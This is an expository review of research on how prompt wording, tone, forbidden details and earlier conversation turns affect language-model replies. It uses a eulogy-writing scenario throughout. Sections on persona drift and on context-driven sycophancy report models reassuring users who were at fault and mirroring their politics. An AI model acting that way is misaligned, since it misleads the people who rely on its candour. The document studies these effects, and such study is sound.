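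A stronger order, to avoid any theme, image or word connected with the secret, reversed the effect. Readers now usually picked the wrong story, because the right one was so far from the secret. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. Anyone who knew about the order could in principle reverse the guess and be right about three times in four. In practice, though, when Holtzman and West told the reader to look for conspicuous absences, it beat chance on the stories of only one of the five models in the table, Opus, with 59.5 per cent. Readers named the hidden word in only 2 of 210 attempts, compared with 45 before.

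Sonnet often avoided a subject by writing about lighthouses instead. Under the stronger order, it used a lighthouse as the main setting in ten or eleven of its 15 stories, including those for "bracket" and "copper". It set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

### Passing details and "don't mention X"

Other studies suggest that forbidding a word can make a model use it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it, especially when related text follows the instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". That request has no other good answer, while a story can be about almost anything. This difference may explain why Holtzman and West never saw a forbidden word appear.

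The difficulty is similar in both cases, since a model has to process the banned word to obey the ban. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked for a concept in models' internal activity. The concept was harder to recover after an instruction to suppress it than after an ordinary mention, but far easier than when it was absent from the prompt.

Suppose a daughter asks for a eulogy for her father and adds "don't mention his illness". A current model will probably leave out the word "illness", but the speech might still dwell on courage, long nights and peace at last. If she tells the model to avoid anything that could suggest illness, the speech might make him sound implausibly vigorous. Neither outcome is certain. Nobody has run the experiment with eulogies, and a prompt full of facts about the man would give the model other material to draw on, which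 is why Holtzman and West think a longer prompt might hide a secret.

It is safest not to mention a detail that doesn't belong in the text. Users who say they are typing in a hotel by the sea gain little from it, and the sea may turn up in what the model writes. If the detail is already in the conversation, starting a new one usually removes it. When a ban is necessary, it probably helps to say what to write about instead. Holtzman and West tried something like this by telling models to concentrate on a second word. With Llama, readers' accuracy on the real secret fell from 79 to 51 per cent, while their accuracy on the second word was 71 per cent. Leakage of the secret fell by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus, but Sonnet did not benefit. So "write about his garden" may work better than "don't write about the hospital", if the daughter is happy for the garden to feature heavily.

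### Do rude prompts get better answers?

Unlike other incidental features, tone has no subject matter to leak into the response. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered more questions correctly when the prompt was rude. Dobariya and Kumar added openings of varying politeness to 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Over ten runs, average accuracy rose steadily from 80.8 per cent for very polite prompts to 84.8 per cent for very rude ones.

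Two months later, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the same two openings in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* and found the opposite tendency. They tested three models on 1,446 questions in six subjects from a standard exam for language models. For each model and subject, they compared very rude prompts with neutral ones and with very polite ones, making 36 comparisons in total. Accuracy was higher with the neutral or very polite prompts in 27 comparisons and with the very rude prompts in five, and the other four were ties.

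That score of 27 to 5 is weak evidence that tone matters. Most of the differences were under two percentage points, and only three of the 36 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about two if tone had no effect. The comparisons also come in pairs that share the same very rude prompts, so one unlucky set of answers can count twice. All three significant results were in philosophy or law, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout did 2 to 3 points worse with rude prompts than with neutral ones. Extra politeness did not reliably help either. GPT-4o mini did 2.1 points worse in philosophy with very polite prompts than with neutral ones.

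In May 2026, Dobariya and Kumar published a follow-up to their October study, also called *Mind Your Tone*. They first repeated the original test and then used 570 questions from 57 subjects, with four models. The table shows accuracy with very polite prompts minus accuracy with very rude ones, in percentage points, so a positive figure means accuracy was higher with very polite prompts.

| Published | Model | Questions | Very polite minus very rude |
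|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-4o | 50 | −4.0 |
| May 2026 | GPT-4o | the same 50 | −0.4 |
| May 2026 | GPT-4o | 570 | −0.2 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 570 | 0.0 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5-nano | 570 | +2.3 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 570 | +5.6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-4o mini | 431 science / 1,015 humanities | +1.4 / +0.5 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 431 science / 1,015 humanities | +1.2 / +0.3 |
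| December 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 431 science / 1,015 humanities | +0.4 / +1.4 |

The October result differs from the others, and the small number of questions explains much of this. With 50 questions, a gap of four percentage points is only two answers. Dobariya and Kumar called the gap highly significant because it recurred over ten runs, but repeated runs show only that GPT-4o answers these questions slightly better after an insult, not that it would do so with another 50. If only two answers changed with the tone, both changes would favour the same tone half the time by chance. Cai and colleagues averaged the runs for each question before comparing the questions, which better tests whether an effect will carry over to new ones.

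In the repeat experiment, the advantage nearly disappeared even on the original questions, and neutral prompts did worst. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between the two, or the first result may have been partly luck.

Some of the disagreement is real, though, because models respond differently to tone. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 3.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, a statistically significant difference in a question-by-question comparison. The follow-up also tested flattery and threats. A threat to destroy the model lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone might switch a model between quick and careful reasoning, though they call this speculative.

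The answer format may matter as well. In the experiments above, the models had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) reports tests in which the models were told to reason step by step on the 570 questions. The gap between the best and worst of seven tones fell from 11.1 to 0.8 points for GPT-5-nano and from 12.5 to 3.0 for Flash Lite, but grew from 1.3 to 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The openings were different too, so the change can't be attributed to reasoning alone, but a user's bad mood probably does less harm than the single-letter tests suggest when the chatbot can explain its answer.

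### Angry, sad and happy prompts

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before questions from six tests, including tests of arithmetic, medicine and reading comprehension. The sentences expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. A sad prompt might open with "I feel like crying over this mess."

Adding an emotional opening changed accuracy very little in most cases. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0 per cent without one and between 94.6 and 95.1 with one. The results varied more on a test about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, where emotion might plausibly be relevant, but the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's. Changing "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" made little further difference on the medical questions. In a smaller check with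 one model and 219 questions, it also made little difference whether a person or GPT-4o had written the emotional sentence.

Rewording the problem itself had a larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues paraphrased the mathematics problems as well, Llama's accuracy fell to between 87.2 and 93.3 per cent, depending on the emotion. A paraphrase can make a problem harder or less clear, so style may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that users who want correct answers should worry more about how they describe the task than about how upset they sound.

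Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. It did better than using one emotion throughout, which suggests that the average effects are small partly because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others.

### Tone and the text of the reply

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers that are right or wrong. A eulogy can be cold, long-winded or sentimental without containing an error. Zhao and colleagues say they did not test open-ended writing, but a few studies have measured the length, content or tone of written replies.

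Kumar and Dobariya counted the tokens in their models' step-by-step explanations. Depending on the model, the tone with the shortest explanations averaged 13 to 44 per cent fewer tokens than the tone with the longest. Accuracy differed much less between tones. GPT-4o averaged 223 tokens after a rude opening and 291 after a flattering one. But the rude opening also asked for brevity, ordering the model not to "give any extra text", and the neutral opening asked for a single letter. Among openings without such requests, GPT-4o's averages differed less, from 286 tokens after a very polite opening to 261 after a threat, although the threat also demanded an instant answer.

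Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, simulated 18,000 whole conversations about recipes. One model played the cook, in one of five styles based partly on real users, and three small models took turns as the assistant. The researchers measured replies at each step of the recipe. The table gives the average for three of the styles.

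| Assistant | Curt and efficient | Polite and engaged | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 42.6 words | 50.2 words | 66.2 words |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.8 words | 53.2 words | 63.2 words |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.3 words | 38.3 words | 44.4 words |

Every model gave impolite cooks longer replies than polite and engaged ones, although one summary in the paper gives the reverse result. The extra length added little information. Compared with replies to polite cooks, replies to impolite cooks contained about 8 per cent fewer separate useful facts with DeepSeek, 3 per cent fewer with Qwen and 4 per cent more with Llama. Cooks who asked many questions got the longest replies, up to 90 per cent longer than those for curt cooks. This difference may reflect curiosity more than politeness, because a cook who types only "next" has asked only for the next step.

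Other results on length conflict. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) links polite prompts to replies about 14 tokens shorter, while Elsweiler and colleagues cite earlier work in which polite prompts tended to get longer replies. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) also examines whether politeness in earlier messages affects later replies. The tasks and definitions of politeness vary so much that there is no good reason to add or omit "please" to change a eulogy's length, and asking for a length is more dependable.

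The tone of the reply matters most for personal writing, but the evidence about it is the weakest. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly -- Until It Does Not* (2025) tested GPT-4 with 156 prompts, a third of them negative in tone. Only 13.5 per cent of the replies were negative, while 58.3 per cent were neutral and 28.2 per cent were positive. GPT-4 rated its own replies, and the paper's percentages for the negative prompts add up to more than 100, so only the overall pattern is of much use. That pattern doesn't fit simple accommodation, in which a speaker shifts towards the other speaker's way of using language. If it also holds for personal writing, a son who writes bitterly about his father may get a gentler eulogy than he wanted.

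## Experiments on what earlier turns do to later ones

Most of the tone experiments used a single message, but a son working on a eulogy might send thirty in an evening. By the last one, most of the context is earlier messages and replies. The effect of his tone might accumulate, so that a curt user gets steadily curter replies, or the latest message might almost entirely determine the tone of the reply. The cleanest test is to send the same final message after different conversations, but only some researchers have done this.

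### Polite and rude histories

*No Universal Courtesy*, from April 2026, comes close to this design. Its prompts, a collection called PLUM, are requests for explanations of subjects such as quantum entanglement, written in five styles: friendly, apologetic, challenging, insulting and a plain command. Five models answered 500 prompts in each of three languages. They answered each prompt once with no earlier conversation, once after polite messages from the user and once after rude ones, which gave 22,500 pairs of prompts and replies. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1 by averaging eight measures, including grammar, readability and how closely each sentence relates to the next.

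The table shows how much of the variation in scores came from the earlier messages and how much from the style of the current prompt.

| Language | Earlier messages | Style of the current prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.1% | 7.8% (not significant) |
| Hindi | 2.8% (not significant) | 5.2% (not significant) |
| Spanish | 3.0% (not significant) | 24.5% |

In English, replies scored 0.030 higher on average after polite messages than after rude ones, a difference of about 5 per cent. The gap was 0.061 for Llama 3 and only 0.009 for GPT-4o mini. In Spanish, the current prompt mattered more, and replies to challenging prompts scored 0.068 higher than replies to friendly ones.

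The paper attributes such differences to the norms of each language. That is possible, but the analysis reduced the 7,500 replies in each language to 75 averages, so it could easily miss an effect. Finding a significant effect in English but not in Spanish also doesn't prove that history matters more in English.

The scores are a bigger problem. One of the eight measures is the similarity between the reply and the user's earlier questions, so the same reply could score lower after rude questions just because it shares less wording with them. Rude histories mainly lowered this measure and the one for grammar. None of the eight covers how warm or formal a reply is.

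Some of the paper's claims also don't match its figures. It says that polite histories in English raised scores by up to 8 to 15 per cent compared with rude ones, but the averages for the five models show gains of 1.5 to 10.6 per cent. It also says that in Spanish, polite histories generally worked best, but three of the five models scored highest after rude ones. The English result is reasonable evidence that earlier messages can make a small difference, but it doesn't show whether a reader would notice.

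### Closer to the assistant or further away

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside models to measure persona drift away from the assistant character. They used three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built their measure as follows:

1. They told the model to play each of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions every time.
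2. They recorded the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes as it writes, and averaged these for each character.
3. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies as an assistant.
4. They drew a line from the average of the characters to the average of the assistant. This line is the Assistant Axis.

Any later reply has a position along the axis. Suppose two numbers were enough to describe the activity, and the averages were (5, 2) for the assistant and (1, 2) for the characters. The axis would then follow the first number, and a reply at (4, 9) would be close to the assistant end, even though its second number is far from both averages.

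Consultant and reviewer roles were near the assistant end of the axis in these models, and bard and ghost roles were far from it. Shifting a model's activity along the axis also changed its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen". After they shifted its activity away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

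Three other models then simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns. In conversations about coding and writing, the tested models drifted only slightly and stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further when the simulated users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI.

To find out what caused these shifts, Lu and colleagues used an embedding of each user message to predict the position of the next reply. The predictions accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position (R²), depending on the model, but only 10 per cent of the variation in the change in position since the previous reply. The researchers concluded that a reply's position depends most strongly on the latest message, and less on the model's previous position.

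The figure of 0.10 is weaker support for this than it may seem. The month predicts a day's temperature fairly well but barely predicts the change from the day before, because both days are usually in the same month. Similarly, a message about grief often follows another message about grief. The higher figures have a related problem, since the latest message also carries information about the conversation that led to it. Lu and colleagues mention this dependence, but their analysis did not compare identical messages at the end of different conversations.

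Models stayed near the assistant end after users asked for a limited task, a technical explanation, practical instructions or changes to a draft. They moved away when users pressed the models to reflect on themselves, revealed emotional vulnerability or asked for a particular authorial voice, such as one that was "rougher, more ironic".

Work on a eulogy can include both kinds of message. "Cut the second paragraph" is an ordinary edit, while "I can't read this without crying, make it sound like him" combines a disclosure with a request for a voice. The second request may need the model to move away from the assistant character. In Gemma and Qwen, "poet" was among the roles least like the default assistant, so a model that never left the assistant character might write rather dull poems. The axis also doesn't measure whether a reply resembles the user's own style.

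In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did keep the final message the same, but they studied long programming sessions. They copied real sessions at several points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model might say it had no preferences after the filler but choose Python after hours of debugging.

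In one long session, 17 of 23 models moved away from the usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly, and it did not generally grow with session length. Unrelated sessions and shuffled ones had a similar effect, so the exact history seems to matter less than the presence of real work in the context.

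The size of the shift is uncertain, because the judges, which were models from five companies, disagreed even on its average direction. The size also varies among recent models. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

### Requested styles that fade

Reani, Zhang and Tian (June 2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found that a style requested at the start of a conversation tends to fade, although one might expect it to grow stronger as each reply in that style adds another example to the context. They tested three models with system prompts that made them either sarcastic or cold, meaning formal, distant and without empathy. For comparison, they also ran the models without either prompt.

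Each version answered the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, covering entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Another model rated the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales, using five people's ratings of 36 replies as a guide. For sarcasm, the ratings covered harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For coldness, they covered empathy and how human the reply seemed. The table shows how far the replies were from the same model's default, early and late in the conversations.

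| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

When told to be sarcastic, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini drifted about 60 per cent of the way back to their default style as the conversation went on, but Gemini drifted only 4 per cent. When told to be cold, all three drifted back by 15 to 28 per cent. Both styles faded more in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment. Someone grieving who asks for plain, unsentimental help might therefore have to ask again after a while.

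Reani and colleagues interpret the fading as a return to the behaviour that developers trained into the models. The sarcasm may also fade because the user's messages take up a growing share of the context, while the instruction to be sarcastic stays the same length. The scripted users never reacted to the sarcasm, whereas a real person might object or join in. Because the styles came from a system prompt, the experiment can't show whether a sarcastic user makes a model more sarcastic.

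Reminders can slow the fading. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full description of the character reduced drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 per cent. Drift fell by 87 per cent when an instruction addressed the specific behaviour that had slipped.

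The 87 per cent figure probably overstates the advantage, because the model that wrote those instructions could see the scores on the same 18 items that measured the drift. Still, telling a model "the last paragraph has turned sentimental again" may well work better than telling it "remember the style I asked for".

### Earlier verdicts, agreement and saved notes

A model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones. In *AMEL* (2026), 12 models each judged a series of items in a single conversation. They tended to judge the next item more negatively after mostly negative verdicts and more positively after mostly positive ones. The average effect was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and was the same after five turns as after fifty. Negative histories had roughly one and a half times as much influence as positive ones.

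The users in this experiment expressed no opinions, so the results were not due to sycophancy. Someone who asks for verdicts on a dozen poems in one chat may get different verdicts than if they had used a separate chat for each poem.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a Llama 3.1 model. When the question stayed the same but the model's earlier behaviour differed, it tended to repeat that behaviour. The tendency was stronger for refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy or candour) than for made-up facts.

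For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they would normally ask one. Each student sent 90 messages on average, all in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave those conversations to several models and tested separately for agreement and for mirroring of political views.

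To measure agreement, the researchers took ten situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only cases in which the forum had decided that the poster had. Each situation ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it suggested no fault on the user's part. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without any earlier conversation, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model also received the student's conversation or notes drawn from it.

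| Model | No earlier conversation | With the student's conversation | With notes about the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The notes resemble the saved memory of commercial chatbots, and in three of the five models they had a much larger effect than the full conversation. But only the notes came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so, as Jain and colleagues suggest, the instruction may matter more than the information about the student. Commercial products may also build and use their notes differently.

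Some of the increase had nothing to do with the student. Conversations about unrelated facts and writing tasks, without any personal details, raised the share by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama figures are less reliable because Llama sometimes replied to long contexts with gibberish, so the researchers excluded 38 per cent of its student conversations and 55 per cent of its unrelated ones.

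The test of political views covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Each model explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, adding the conversation did not significantly change the ratings.

Mirroring did depend on whether the model could work out the student's politics. The researchers had the model describe the student's views and asked the student how accurate the description was. When the description was very accurate, the model's explanations matched the student's views more closely than when it could not infer any, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini. So a longer context alone may make a model agree more, but the model can mirror a view only if it has some idea what the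 view is.

Neither test involved the user's style, and Jain and colleagues leave the mirroring of tone and style to future research. The result on agreement still matters for feedback on personal writing. A woman who asks whether her eulogy is unfair to her brother might get a more reassuring answer from a chatbot that has notes about her than from one that doesn't.

### One request in several pieces

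People often supply details as they think of them. A son might ask for a eulogy, then mention that his father drove a bus, and later that his father disliked church. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this pattern in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting each of 600 complete requests into pieces. A model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. The six tasks included writing code, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables of data and summarising documents.

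Across 15 models, performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the request was divided across several turns than when the model received it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, performance was 95 per cent of the original level, so the drop was not due to information lost in dividing the request.

Most of the fall in scores came from inconsistency between attempts at the same request. A model's best attempts, measured by the top tenth of its scores, were only 16 per cent worse than with the complete request, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

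An early assumption can persist because the model's own replies stay in the context. With a eulogy, it might happen like this:

1. The son writes "Write something for my father's funeral", and the model produces a complete speech at once. To fill the gaps, it invents a father who sang hymns every Sunday.
2. Nothing in the draft marks the hymns as a guess, so they look much like a fact the son supplied.
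3. The son says that his father drove a bus. The model adds a paragraph about the bus and keeps the rest.
4. The son says that his father disliked church. The model removes the hymns but leaves in a line about the faith that sustained him.

This example is invented, but Laban and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in their tasks. Models offered full solutions too early, relied too much on their previous attempts, and wrote longer answers as the conversation went on. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so they were more likely to miss details from the middle. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

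Repeating the information helped only partly. In some conversations, the simulated user restated all of it in one final message. The table shows the average scores on four tasks.

| Model | Pieces revealed one by one | The same, then all repeated at the end | All pieces in one message, no earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

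The last two columns come close to the ideal comparison, because the final message contained essentially the same information in both. With the earlier conversation included, GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower and GPT-4o mini about 18 points lower, even though the final message contained everything necessary. This is some of the strongest evidence that a model's response depends on more than the latest message.

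Newer models still have the problem to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that the fall in accuracy had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and up to 0.224 for the other three. Grok scored highest on complete requests but fell more than Luna, so doing well on single requests doesn't guarantee steady performance over several turns.

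They then tested how much of the drop in scores came from the models' own replies. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average drop. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions, but fell by 0.133 on programming, probably because the earlier programming replies contained useful work.

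The average change was small, but individual results changed more, in both directions. On tasks with right or wrong answers, about half of the failures became successes, and 15 per cent of the successes became failures. Some of these results would have changed by chance. But in 40 selected conversations with the model Qwen3-14B, replacing the replies improved scores much more than running the last step again.

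Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 per cent of these, at least one replacement improved the result, although most individual replacements changed nothing. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference. A bad early draft can thus worsen the final result, but it is not the only reason models do worse when information arrives in pieces.

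*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation, that models misread what a particular user wants because they have learned to expect an average user. Rewriting the user's input to make the intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) instead trained models to wait for all the information and then answer as if it had arrived in one message. This largely closed the gap, though the simulated users never changed their minds or took anything back. Both results suggest that the problem is not inevitable in multi-turn conversation.

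All of this evidence comes from tasks scored against an answer or a set of required points. In personal writing, seeing a draft can help people work out what they want, so revealing details gradually has a benefit that these experiments can't measure. But once the son has settled the details, it makes sense for him to start a new chat and put them in one message, along with any lines he wants to keep from the old draft.

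### Does a user's manner build up?

Lu and colleagues' emphasis on the latest message is compatible with the effects of earlier verdicts, saved notes and premature drafts. Their users' messages ranged from requests for checklists to questions about a machine's inner life. When the latest messages differ that much, they will account for most of the variation, and any effect of the earlier conversation will look small. That effect is easier to detect when the final message stays the same, as in the tests by Ding and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues.

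The studies also measured different features of a reply. A reply can be close to the assistant end of the axis and still contain hymns from a bad first draft. A grammatical, readable reply can do well on most of PLUM's measures and still be far too reassuring about a family quarrel.

The fading of sarcasm seems harder to reconcile with models' tendency to repeat their earlier verdicts. Training may discourage sarcasm towards a user without equally discouraging a model from calling a fifth poem weak. If so, models would repeat themselves most readily when this doesn't conflict with their training. Gemini's lasting sarcasm suggests that the conflict is stronger in some models than in others, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

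These experiments provide little evidence that the influence of earlier turns grows with every turn. Five turns of verdicts had the same effect as fifty, the shift in programming sessions appeared early, and splitting a request into two pieces was enough to disrupt it. If a user's manner works similarly, ten curt messages might have little more effect than three.

That remains a guess, because none of these experiments varied how a user wrote over a long conversation and then measured the style of the model's writing. PLUM comes closest, but its scores don't measure whether a reply is warm or cold. Researchers have mostly used records of real chats to study whether replies move towards a user's style turn by turn.

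## Records of real conversations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the prompts and nobody needed the replies. Records of real chats, known as logs, contain requests that people worded in their own way because they wanted something. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed 211,000 real requests to ChatGPT and found that their language differed significantly from the language people use in similar requests to each other.

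Logs of real conversations are poor evidence that phrasing changes a model's replies, because people who write differently also tend to ask for different things. For example, casual requests for eulogies might get shorter replies than formal ones only because more of the casual writers wanted a few lines for a card. The logs don't include the reply a casual writer would have received if they had phrased the same request formally.

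Much of the public research uses WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models through the website Hugging Face in exchange for permission to publish their chats. The original release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one has 4.8 million, up to July 2025. Each conversation includes a scrambled version of the user's internet address, which researchers use as a rough substitute for the user's identity.

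WildChat's users are unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared them with about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In late summer 2024, requests to generate text made up 55.3 per cent of WildChat conversations but only 11.6 per cent of Copilot ones. Overall, WildChat most resembled the heaviest Copilot users, and many of its later prompts came from programs that repeatedly sent the same template. Percentages from WildChat therefore describe keen early users of a free service, and may be inaccurate for people who use a chatbot only once.

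### Do replies take on the user's words?

Accommodation between people is common and mostly unconscious. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked for it in WildChat conversations in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. She took up to 5,000 conversations per language, each with two to ten exchanges, and scored the model's accommodation like this:

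score = P(reply has feature | user's message has it) − P(reply has feature)

The first term is the share of replies that contain the feature, counting only replies to messages that also contain it. The second is the share of all replies that contain it. Suppose that in 100 exchanges the word "garden" appears in 10 of the user's messages and 30 of the replies, and that 8 of those 30 replies answer one of the 10 messages. The first term is 8/10, or 0.80, the second is 30/100, or 0.30, and the score is the difference, 0.50. A score of zero would mean that the user's choice of words made no difference. Blevins scored the user's accommodation by swapping the roles and looking at how users responded to the model's replies.

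She used two kinds of feature, function words and the 100 most common nouns in the conversations. Function words include pronouns, articles and negations such as "not", and people use them with little thought. For comparison, she also scored conversations between people, using the everyday conversations in DailyDialog and a set of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives the English results.

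| Who is responding | Function words | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | .068 | .213 | .442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| People in DailyDialog | .036 | −.005 (not significant) | .132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | .022 | .012 (not significant) | .104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | .020 | .011 (not significant) | .103 |

Users adapted their wording to ChatGPT's about as much as people adapt theirs to each other's, except that they picked up its negations more. ChatGPT's adaptation scores were about twice its users' for function words and three times for nouns. The model also scored higher than its users in the other seven languages.

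Blevins found that accommodation did not grow steadily during a conversation. Of the 32 trends tested, one for each combination of language, speaker and kind of feature, only ten were significant, and they went in both directions. ChatGPT's score for English nouns rose by about .008 per exchange, while its score for Chinese nouns fell by .053. English function words, which are closer to what most people mean by style, showed no significant trend. These results fit the guess that ten curt messages have little more effect than three. But Blevins points out that two speakers who match each other at a constant rate may still come to sound more alike.

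One objection to the noun scores is that a reply has to mention what the user asked about. Blevins tried to address this by keeping only nouns with at least one synonym, where a dictionary database allowed it, so that each noun would represent a choice. But the English list includes "code", "file", "character" and "student", and calling a Python file a "document" would be confusing. Similarly, if a daughter asks for a eulogy that mentions her father's garden, the word "garden" in the speech isn't evidence that the model has adopted her style. Function words depend less on the topic, and for them the gap between ChatGPT and its users is only .033.

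A less obvious problem is that the formula favours whoever writes more. In the garden example, suppose the connection is equally strong in the other direction, so that users repeat the word after 8 of the 30 replies that contain it. The user's score is then 8/30 − 10/100, or about 0.17, a third of the model's 0.50. The scores differ only because "garden" occurs in three times as many replies as messages, as it easily might if the replies are longer. ChatGPT's replies are usually longer than its users' messages, so some of the gap, perhaps much of it, may come from length. Nobody can work out how much from Blevins's tables, because they give the scores but not how often each side used each word.

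### Putting a model into a human conversation

An earlier experiment avoids some of these difficulties. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took human conversations from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews, and had a model write one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onwards. They compared each of the model's lines with the speaker's original line at that point and with a random line from the same collection. They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, half before post-training and half after, and limited each response to 40 tokens.

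The researchers measured function words, repeated names, the share of new words, and length. For length they used this formula, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of words in the two lines:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

A 30-word answer to a 10-word message scores 1 − 20/40, or 0.5, and an answer of equal length scores 1. Swapping the two speakers does not change the score, so the measure doesn't favour whoever writes more.

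Models adapted to the conversation, often more than a person would. Three collections and 16 models gave 48 comparisons for each measure. In 81 per cent of them, models matched the previous line's length significantly better than random lines did, and in 62.5 per cent, better than the real speaker did. They also used fewer new words than the real speaker in 79 per cent.

However, post-trained models generally adapted less than models without post-training. On DailyDialog, the post-trained Llama models were close to people for most kinds of function word, and the post-trained Gemma models adapted less than people for several. The exception was names, which post-trained models repeated too often. This casts doubt on the claim that ChatGPT, which is also post-trained, imitates its users' style far more than a person would. The two results may not conflict, since the models, tasks and measures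 differ, but the effect was weaker in the study that used short responses and compared them with a human answer.

Even here, a high score didn't always mean that a model had adapted to the previous line. The largest Llama model without post-training rarely used words such as "some" and "many", whether or not the previous line contained one. Only 27 per cent of the previous lines did, so the model matched most of them by leaving such words out.

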